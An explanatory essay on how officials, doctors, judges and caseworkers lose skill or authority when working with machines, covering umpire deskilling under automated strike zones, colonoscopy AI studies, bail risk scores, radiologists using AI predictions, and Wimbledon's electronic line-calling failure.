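Relying on a machine can leave officials worse at a task in several ways. An ability may fade from disuse. An official may keep the ability but stop paying attention to something the machine covers. A beginner who starts out with the machine may never learn the task at all. These differences matter when the machine breaks down. An inattentive official may need only a warning, but a faded ability takes practice to restore, and someone who never learned the task won't be able to take over.

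### Umpires who went back to working alone

Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied umpires in a Single-A league that automated its strike zone in 2021 and a Triple-A league that did so in 2022. The umpire heard the machine's call through an earpiece and announced it. Seventeen umpires worked in the Single-A league and 66 in the Triple-A league. Cho compared their accuracy before and after automation with that of umpires who had never used the machine, adjusting for pitch location, the count and the players involved. The data cover more than 62,000 games from 2017 to 2023.

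While the machine was in use, calls were 6.4 percentage points more accurate. When umpires returned to judging alone, they were 2.0 points less accurate than before they used it, which means about three more mistakes in a game of about 150 ball-strike calls. On pitches near the edge of the zone, the decline was 3.7 points.

Umpires recovered slowly after a full season with the machine. They were 3.6 points below their old level in their first game back, 1.7 points below about halfway through the season, and still about one point below after more than 20 games. A major league umpire works behind the plate about 28 times a season, so recovery took most of a year.

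In 2023, Triple-A used the machine from Tuesday to Thursday and had umpires call pitches themselves from Friday to Sunday, which allowed a cleaner comparison. Umpires rotate between positions on the field, so chance largely decided how many games each umpire worked with the machine. After one game with the machine, an umpire's accuracy in the next unaided game was about 0.3 points lower, and after two in a row it was 1.2 points lower. After three, the estimated drop was 1.0 points, which could be due to chance.

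Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. The pandemic cancelled the 2020 minor-league season, leaving those umpires without professional games for a year. In their first month back, their accuracy had fallen by only about 0.8 points compared with major league umpires, who had worked a shortened season. A year away apparently did less harm than a season of announcing a machine's calls. Cho suggests that umpires with the machine had less reason to keep their skills up, or lost confidence in them. However, only 84 of the 167 minor-league umpires in this comparison came back in 2021. They had been about as accurate as the umpires who left, but they may have been the ones who kept practising.

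### Worse eyes or a different strike zone?

Some of the lost accuracy may reflect a different strike zone rather than a loss of skill. In July 2021 the league widened the machine's zone by two inches on each side and lowered its top by 3.5 inches, while umpires working alone kept the old zone. An umpire who had announced the machine's calls for months could easily have continued to apply parts of its zone when working alone.

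Cho checked this by grading umpires against the altered zone. Their accuracy still fell, which he takes as evidence that they had not simply learned the machine's standard. But it fell by 0.9 points instead of 2.0, so learning the new zone could account for about half of the decline. The types of mistake also fit that explanation. Per 100 calls, umpires wrongly called about 2.5 more strikes and 0.5 fewer balls than before. Someone used to a wider zone would make these errors, though an umpire who was less sure of what he saw might also lean towards "strike".

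The recorded pitch locations could also have distorted the result. Some minor-league parks had no tracking cameras, so people plotted pitches by hand, and the umpire's call may have influenced where they put a close one. An umpire who moved from such a park to one with cameras would then seem to get worse. Cho still found a decline of 1.5 points when using only hand-plotted locations. The 2023 Triple-A analysis used only camera data and implied a loss of 2.0 points for an umpire who worked every game with the machine. The decline is therefore probably real, but it is uncertain how large it is and how much of it comes from umpires losing the ability to see where a pitch went.

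The most accurate umpires seemed to lose the most. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points among umpires who were in the top quarter before automation and by 0.9 points among those in the bottom quarter, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Better umpires have more skill to lose, but some of this difference may be regression to the mean. An umpire who has an unusually good year tends to do worse the next, with or without a machine.

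Cho also found signs of a wider loss. In the major leagues in 2023, umpires who had used the machine the year before faced more replay reviews when they worked first base, where they judge whether a runner beat the throw. Replay officials overturned about 0.09 more of their calls per game, an increase of 69%. But no machine had ever made those calls, and Cho compared different umpires instead of following the same ones over time. The umpires who had used the machine were younger and less experienced, which could explain the difference.

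### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the colon to look for growths (polyps). Software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software was off on some days, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

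The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier and may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but did not know why more than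 a third of the patients had been referred.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the software found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% at the same centres without it a few months earlier. Lost skill could fully explain this difference only if it outweighed the software's benefit. A change in the patients would more simply explain the low rates both with and without the software, although the difference between 25.3% and the earlier rate could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if using the software makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare aided and unaided examinations by the same doctors will exaggerate its benefits.

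Outside experts were cautious. Zhou (2025) noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that it was unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

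A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

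| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Unaided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegians, the data are compatible with any result between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. They had also stopped using the software altogether when the researchers tested them, whereas the Poles were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software.

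In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection held steady after the software arrived and improved among the doctors who were already best at finding adenomas. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and general improvement could hide a small loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

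### Cricket's no-balls and the limits of attention

If the Polish doctors did get worse, they may have become less watchful without losing any ability. Zhou describes an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to draw a box around a polyp may still search less widely when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which readers detected less when they merely expected computer support.

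People may not notice this happening. Robohub, a robotics news site, describes an experiment in which participants inspected items for defects alongside a robot. After seeing the robot flag many defects correctly, they caught fewer themselves, although they thought they were paying as much attention as before. Linda Onnasch, the study's senior author, noted that eye tracking doesn't show how well people process what they see.

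Cricket took the front-foot no-ball call away from the on-field umpire partly because it competed with other calls for the umpire's attention. A bowler must land with some part of the front foot behind a line called the popping crease. If he oversteps, the delivery is a no-ball, which gives the batting side a run and protects the batter from most ways of getting out. The umpire had to look down at the bowler's foot and then up in time to follow the ball, which can reach the batter in about half a second. In 2020 the International Cricket Council began giving the call to the television umpire, who checks the foot on replay after each delivery.

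The umpire on the field can now watch the ball from the start, which may improve other decisions. Baseball umpires seem to have limited attention. They call pitches more accurately at pivotal moments and less accurately after a series of such moments, according to a University of Maryland summary of research led by the economist Jim Archsmith. An umpire who stops watching the bowler's front foot may therefore be using attention well, as long as someone else is watching the foot.

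In December 2021, the equipment for checking every delivery for no-balls failed before a Test match between Australia and England in Brisbane, so the umpires on the field had to call them again. The England bowler Ben Stokes appeared to dismiss David Warner, but a replay showed that Stokes had overstepped. The Australian broadcaster Channel Seven then showed that he had overstepped 14 times in his first five overs, and that the umpires had missed almost all of these no-balls.

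Umpires were already missing many no-balls before the call moved to television, which was one reason for moving it. In November 2019, the same broadcaster counted 21 uncalled no-balls in two sessions at the same ground. The umpires' later lapse may therefore not have come from a year or more of leaving the job to television. The two counts involve different bowlers and umpires, so they can't show whether umpires had become worse, but they do show that handing the call back at short notice was a poor backup.

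### Where beginners learn

A newcomer who starts with the machine has no earlier skill to fall back on. In a randomised trial published in 2026 by Anthropic, an AI company, 52 mostly junior software developers completed coding tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. They were not significantly faster on average. Participants who handed all the coding to the assistant saved some time but learned little.

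How much participants learned seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. The researchers identified six patterns of use, and in three of them participants stayed mentally engaged and still learned well. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the engaged ones may have been keener to learn in the first place. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't test long-term retention. And learning a programming library is very different from learning to judge a pitch.

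Evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. The inexperienced Norwegians found polyps in more patients while using the software, and when they later worked without it, they did at least as well as they had at the start. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. All seven had also gained more than a year's experience by then, so they might have improved anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors' later independent work and found better results among those who had trained with the software. With so few doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. The software may teach beginners what to look for by pointing out polyps they would have missed.

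Baseball tests its machines in the minor leagues, where future major league umpires learn to call pitches. In Cho's study, umpires with less than six years' professional experience lost 5.3 points of accuracy after working with the machine, while those with more than nine years lost 1.8. Umpires who had worked major league games also lost less than those who had not, perhaps because their skills were better established, or because they had more reason to maintain them, since the majors still had umpires call every pitch.

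At the top tennis tournaments, the job that trained many chair umpires is disappearing. As line judges, they learned to judge fast balls and saw up close how an experienced colleague dealt with an angry player. A full crew had one chair umpire and up to nine line judges, according to Almog and colleagues, so a tournament that replaces its line judges with cameras removes up to nine of these jobs from every match.

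Chair umpires at such tournaments no longer need to call lines well, so losing that skill may not matter much while the cameras work. But they still have to make unpopular decisions in front of a crowd, and line judging let them practise this with less at stake. Smaller tournaments without cameras could take over as the training ground, but only until they can afford line-calling systems, and cheaper systems are already reaching the lower levels of the game. Tennis would then have to train people as chair umpires from the start, through simulated matches or as assistants to experienced umpires, instead of relying on former line judges.

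### Answers before the call and feedback after it

Umpiring has also improved while machines were in use. Lee and colleagues report that Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024) found major league umpires became more precise over successive seasons, although some of their biases persisted. During this period, umpires called every pitch themselves and learned later how they had done. Cho describes report cards after games and evaluations at mid-season and after the season. The gains in precision largely continued in 2026.

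The feedback may not have caused the improvement. Baseball has also replaced older umpires with younger ones, who tend to be more accurate, and umpires who know the league is grading them have a reason to concentrate. Lee and colleagues cite Bradbury, who studied an early camera system and found some evidence that monitoring reduced shirking, but emphasised that umpires were responding to the league's instructions. No group of major league umpires worked through the same years without feedback, so these influences are difficult to separate.

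Even so, feedback should help when it comes after an unaided call. Suppose an umpire sees a pitch as an inch inside the zone, calls a strike and later learns that it was an inch outside. He now knows the direction and size of his error. If he keeps making the same mistake at the bottom edge, he can move his threshold there. With enough practice he may also learn to see the difference between balls and strikes more clearly, which would improve his sensitivity.

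An umpire who hears "ball" in his earpiece before he has made up his mind can't learn this way, because he has no call of his own to compare with the answer. Even if he had a vague impression of a strike, he may quickly persuade himself that the pitch had looked low. The umpires in Cho's study got worse even though they heard the machine's call on some 150 pitches a game, which in principle should have been excellent training. This suggests that hearing the right answer teaches an umpire little unless he has first made his own call, though some of them may have got worse because they learned the machine's zone too well.

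Tennis fits this explanation, since officials who made their own calls before any review showed no clear loss of accuracy. But they received much less feedback than baseball umpires, because players challenged only some calls and, for the first couple of years, Hawk-Eye's measurements weren't used in officials' formal evaluations. The tennis result therefore shows that officials can keep their skill when review comes after their decision, but it doesn't show that such review improves their skill.

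Colonoscopy doesn't fit this explanation as easily. The software marks a polyp while the doctor is still searching, sometimes before the doctor has noticed it, yet the Norwegian beginners' skill doesn't seem to have suffered. Perhaps this is because the doctor still had to search the rest of the colon and decide what each marked spot was, whereas the umpire with the earpiece only had to repeat what he heard. An experiment with trainee umpires could test the explanation directly. They would all call the same recorded pitches, half of them hearing the machine's answer before making their own call and half hearing it after, and everyone would be tested without the machine a month later.

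## Do judges, doctors and caseworkers still decide for themselves when a machine advises them?

Judges, doctors and caseworkers are allowed to reject a machine's advice, unlike the umpire with an earpiece, who had to announce the machine's call. The effective authority they keep is harder to measure than an umpire's.

Researchers can't directly check a bail judge's decision to detain a defendant, because nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, discusses this "selective label" problem. It also discusses the problem that a sentencing judge may care about punishment and deterrence as well as risk. A long sentence for a low-risk burglar therefore doesn't prove that the judge got the risk wrong.

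Risk scores use recorded facts such as age and criminal history, while a judge may also notice a gang tattoo or hear the defendant express remorse. Some of what she notices will help her predict his behaviour and some will mislead her, so rejecting a score may make her prediction better or worse.

### Telling good advice from bad

An official who usually follows good advice may still have all her authority, depending on how she responds when the advice is wrong. Suppose two caseworkers each decide 1,000 claims with a machine that gives the right advice on 900 of them. Each claim has only two possible outcomes, so overriding wrong advice always produces the right decision.

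| | Right advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker | 870 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 940 |
| Second caseworker | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 820 |

Both overseers follow the machine 90% of the time, so counting overrides wouldn't distinguish them. But the first rejects 70% of the wrong advice and only 3% of the right advice, and makes 40 more correct decisions than the machine would alone. The second rejects 10% of each, as she might if she chose at random, and makes 80 fewer correct decisions than the machine would.

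Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led one to reject it. The second caseworker accepted wrong advice 90 times, but that doesn't prove automation bias, because she might have made the same mistakes without the machine. If she would have decided 60 of those claims correctly on her own, following the advice caused 60 errors. If nobody recorded her opinions before she saw the advice, researchers can estimate the number of such errors by comparing her with similar caseworkers who get no advice.

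*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Errors of omission are easier to overlook because the official may never realise there was anything to disagree about.

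Sentencing guidelines turn the facts of a case into a recommended sentence, and people sometimes miscalculate it. These mistakes give researchers a rare chance to see how officials respond to advice. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), cited in Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), used them to show that recommendations that were too high or too low changed the sentences judges gave.

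### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Advice can also change decisions without giving officials any new information. In Kentucky, a pretrial officer would phone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describe the case, and the judge would set bail within a few minutes. The officer could mention the defendant's risk level, which was low (0 to 5 points on a checklist), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new state law made release without money bail the recommended decision for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

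Albright examined about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but judges heard that the first was "moderate" risk and the second "high". Albright measured how much the gap in lenient decisions between these groups widened after the law took effect, and found that such decisions rose by about 40% for defendants just below the cut-off.

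The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges got new information. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results suggested that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the recommendation's cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, although any judge could already see that they were low-risk.

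Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can see that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or reoffending, and expects 5 units of blame if he does. Releasing him then carries 1 unit of expected blame. She considers detaining a defendant as bad as 1.2 units of blame, and money bail would keep half of such defendants in jail, so she rates money bail at 0.6 and chooses it. If a recommendation to release him would halve the blame, the expected blame for release falls to 0.5 and she releases him, though she still thinks the risk is 20%.

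Some anecdotes support this. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail went on to kill. Those calls came partly because the bail had gone against a risk assessment.

But the Kentucky results also fit other explanations. The recommendation came from a statute, so judges may have followed it because the legislature wanted them to, or to avoid having to give a reason. In 2024 Albright put the effect at 50% and attributed it to "reputational cover". In a later abstract, Albright put it at 30–40% and referred more generally to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

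Whatever their motives, judges lost some effective authority to the legislature. Before the law, they had granted lenient bail in 32% of cases, but the law recommended it in 90%. A checklist cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched their existing practice. The checklist only ranked defendants by risk, and legislators decided how much risk was acceptable, much as baseball executives decided where the strike zone ends.

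### Are judges right when they override?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether judges improve on a risk tool when they reject its recommendations. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

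To grade these overrides, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The timing of shifts largely determined which judge got which case, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 70% of a low-scoring group, and 12% of those released miss court or get arrested again. A more lenient judge releases 85%, and 14% of those released do so. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16%. Angelova and colleagues repeated this estimate for many cut-offs on the risk scale, then compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would therefore perform equally well in this comparison.

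About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 750 extra cases over the period. The shares of judges depend on the estimates for detained defendants. If the researchers had ignored the near-random assignment of judges, their data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

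The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants whose recorded facts were similar. But they made better use of information the algorithm didn't use. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to pretrial officers' warnings about, for example, a threat to a witness. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

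These judges still had effective authority, though most of them used it badly by the standard the law set. The law there told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released a sick defendant out of compassion could count as a poor predictor. But the results were similar when the researchers looked separately at different types of misconduct and groups of defendants, so such decisions are less likely to explain the whole gap.

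A randomised trial that gave judges a risk score in some of its 1,891 cases and not in others found less influence. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that the score might make decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men whom it rated as risky. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, later analyses found that judges with the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time but had error rates similar to those of judges without it, and this held across sex and race. Kentucky's recommendation may have had a bigger effect because a new law backed it and following it meant departing much further from judges' usual practice.

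Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign so far that judges rely too much on risk scores. The trial supports them, but the frequent overrides they also mention are weaker evidence, since the second caseworker in the table overrides as often as the first. Most of the scores they review are fairly simple statistical tools, and they found only one in use that relied on advanced machine learning. This research can't show how a judge would respond to a language model that argued for its answer in fluent prose.

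### Why better predictions didn't help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays without other information and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI, an academic program from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. According to the deference formula, most of the radiologists should usually have deferred to the AI when they disagreed with it.

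When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they gave probabilities that were about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Clinical histories, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%, so this should have been an ideal case for collaboration. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's prediction would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

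The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also did harm when the radiologist, working alone, had been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist updates her opinion:

log odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds without the AI)

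For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and she counts as evidence from the AI only what it adds to what she already knows. The radiologists' *d* was close to 1, but their *b* was smaller, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. The researchers call this "automation neglect". By itself, this neglect can't make a decision worse, because the radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough.

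The harm came from the radiologists' second mistake, which was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, which makes the odds 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as likely in patients who have it, so the odds rise to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI also gives 31%, based only on the same shadow, so its prediction adds no new information and she should stay at 31%. If she treats the prediction as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 64%. If she also gives the AI only half weight, she multiplies by two instead and reaches 47%, because underweighting the AI partly offsets the double counting.

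Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. The specialists' shared opinion could be wrong, but the results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases on which it was clear. The radiologists also knew that they were reading old cases and couldn't hurt anyone, though they performed about as well as the doctors who had originally read the same X-rays. They had trouble combining two opinions, which is a different problem from the loss of unaided skill that researchers suspected in colonoscopy.

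### Child-protection workers and risk scores

Child-protection agencies receive more reports of possible abuse than they can investigate, and some give their staff a score that predicts the risk to each child. At one agency, a software fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call workers' decisions moved closer to the scores after the agency introduced the tool, but that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. In this respect they resembled the first caseworker in the table. They probably didn't need to know about the fault, because they could compare each score with the caller's allegation. They may still have followed some of the wrong scores.

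Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether workers could see an algorithm's assessment when choosing which reports to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, they found 29% fewer hospital admissions for child injuries when workers could see the assessment. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so this measure largely avoids the selective label problem. Serious injuries are rare, however, so the percentage may depend on a small number of children.

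The workers achieved this without obeying the score. In the trial's early results, those who could see it became less likely to investigate families it rated high-risk and more likely to investigate families it rated low-risk. Grimon and Mills report that workers looked more carefully at information that complemented the algorithm. Perhaps the score summarized a family's recorded history, so workers could concentrate on what the caller had just reported. Judging the tool by how often workers agreed with it would have made it look like a failure.

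Supervisors in Northampton County followed their risk scores more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, but this is weaker evidence of benefit than a fall in injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people might report. Neither trial found that the algorithm worsened racial disparities, and in Grimon and Mills's trial it reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

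### When officials give way and when they resist

Officials defer more when they have more to lose from a visible mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges soon returned to their usual behavior, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Fear of blame is the more likely reason, since the algorithm can't have become more trustworthy for only a few weeks. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) similarly describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressure.

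Supervisors, like elections, can make it harder for officials to depart from a machine's advice. In June 2017, a risk tool for US immigration officers stopped recommending release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who did release someone. Albright reports that releases fell by half. The tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the end of release recommendations may not explain the whole drop. But an officer who kept to the old standard now had to override the tool and risk being overruled by a supervisor.

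In experiments cited by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, people followed advice more closely if they saw it before giving a provisional answer of their own. Answering first protects independence, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision. In one part of the radiology experiment, participants read every X-ray alone before seeing the AI's predictions, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses.

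Judges don't always defer more to a machine as they become familiar with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), which found that automated recommendations influenced judges less over time. The judges may have lost confidence in the tool, or the reform behind it may have lost momentum.

Resisting the machine's advice works best when officials have relevant evidence that the machine lacks, as the call workers and the best bail judges did. But extra evidence isn't enough. The weaker bail judges read the same pretrial reports as the better ones, and radiologists gained nothing from the AI on average even when they also had the clinical history. An official has to know which of her evidence is informative and how much of it the machine's advice already reflects. The right to override the machine doesn't give her that knowledge, and neither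 does a legal duty to oversee it.

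## What can officials still do when every call is automated?

Officials working under full automation usually have to accept the machine's calls, whereas a radiologist can reject a machine's advice. The officials still have to run the match, announce decisions and cope when the system fails. Officials at Wimbledon and in Korean baseball got into trouble over these duties, each time because of a single call.

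### What Wimbledon left to the chair umpire

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced all its line judges with an automated system. Prakash put their number at about 300 in *Wimbledon will evict line judges from its tennis matches after 147 years* (2024). An automated voice now calls "out" or "fault", and a ball that lands in gets no call. Players can no longer challenge line calls. Sally Bolton, the All England Club's chief executive, said in the club's *Operational updates for The Championships 2025* (2024) that it wanted maximum accuracy and the same conditions that players had at other events.

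About 80 former line judges stayed on as court assistants, according to an essay by Feng Li, a professor of information management, that Armstrong (2025) posted for City St George's, University of London. The assistants have no say in the calls. The ITF's *Grand Slam Rulebook 2026* (2026) lists such assistants' duties, which include going with players on toilet breaks.

The chair umpire kept much more authority. Under the rulebook, the umpire times the breaks, announces the score, tries to control the crowd and decides whether the court is fit for play. The umpire also settles questions of fact, such as whether a ball bounced twice, and players can't appeal those rulings to the tournament referee. But the clause on overruling mentions only line umpires. It lets the chair umpire reverse a line umpire's clear mistake, but only immediately.

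### A missing call on Centre Court

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was serving at 4–4 in the first set of her fourth-round Wimbledon match against Sonay Kartal of Britain. She was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a backhand well past the baseline, but no call came. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted the point. An automated voice called "STOP STOP", according to *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests* (Sridhar, 2025).

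Helwerth told the crowd he was checking whether the system was running, and made a phone call. He then announced that the system had been unable to track the ball, and ordered a replay of the point. Kartal won the replayed point and the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

The BBC's *'Human error'* reports that an operator had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the server's side of the court. It stayed off for one game and missed three calls. Helwerth had made the first two of those calls himself, without knowing the tracking was off.

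The electronic system makes no call when a ball lands in, so its silence can also mean that it is switched off. Two other officials should have told Helwerth that the system was down, according to *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025). Without that warning, he couldn't be sure whether he would be making a call the system had missed or contradicting a working system.

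The rules allowed the umpire to make the third call as well. Under the wording quoted by the BBC, if the system fails to make a call, "the call shall be made by the chair ...". He should order a replay only if he can't tell where the ball landed. A replay could not have given the right result here, because if the ball was out, Pavlyuchenkova had already won the game, and if it was in, she had stopped a rally without good reason and should have lost the point.

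It isn't clear how sure Helwerth was that the ball was out. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had seen it out, and she guessed he had been scared to take such a big decision. Bolton assumed he hadn't seen it properly. He may have thought it was out without being certain. A chair umpire who overrules a line judge has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and someone used to that standard might well hesitate on a game point. His two earlier calls suggest he could still judge a line when he had to, so lost skill is not the obvious explanation.

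### What the club changed

The club apologised to both players and removed operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking manually. "This error cannot now be repeated," it said in a statement quoted in the BBC's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025). That promise covered only errors caused by switching the system off. RNZ (2025) reported that a day later, in a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the automated voice called "fault" on a ball that had landed in, and the players had to replay the point.

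The club announced video review on six show courts for 2026. This made the chair umpire's remaining judgements easier to contest, because players could now challenge decisions such as whether a ball had bounced twice or a player had distracted an opponent. Sky Sports' *Wimbledon* reported that they could request unlimited reviews. They still couldn't challenge the electronic line calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026).

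Scoreboards would also show "out" and "fault", because spectators had struggled to hear the voice. That wouldn't have revealed the failure in Kartal's match, since the scoreboard would have stayed blank whether the ball was in or the system was off. The French Open avoided the problem by keeping its line judges for 2026 (Sky Sports, *French Open will retain human line judges for 2026*).

### Korean baseball without the umpire's judgement

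Since 2024, the plate umpire in Korea has heard a machine's ball and strike calls through an earpiece and announced them. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, compared 1.2 million pitches from before and after the change to see whether calls on pitches near the edge of the zone depended on anything besides where the ball went.

| Influence on the chance of a called strike | Human umpires, 2022–23 | ABS, 2024–26 |
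|---|---|---|
| Batter well ahead in the count | +6.1 points | +0.7 |
| Batter has two strikes | −6.7 points | +0.2 |
| Star batter | −1.5 points | −0.3 |

The small differences left under ABS probably reflect slight differences in pitch location, because the count and the batter's reputation do not affect the machine's calls. Under human umpires, the same catchers gained extra strikes from one season to the next by "framing", which means catching a pitch in a way that makes it look like a strike. Under ABS, catchers' results were indistinguishable from chance. Human umpires had shown no detectable favouritism towards the home team for ABS to remove.

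The evidence on star hitters is less settled. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that prominent batters walked less, struck out more and reached base less often in 2024 than in 2023. One of them, Jimin Song, said in a statement quoted by Popular Science that umpires may previously have favoured big-name batters on close pitches. Cho and Lee also found some favouritism in the calls, but only about one run's worth per star batter a season. When they compared pitches less precisely by location, the estimate shrank and could have been due to chance.

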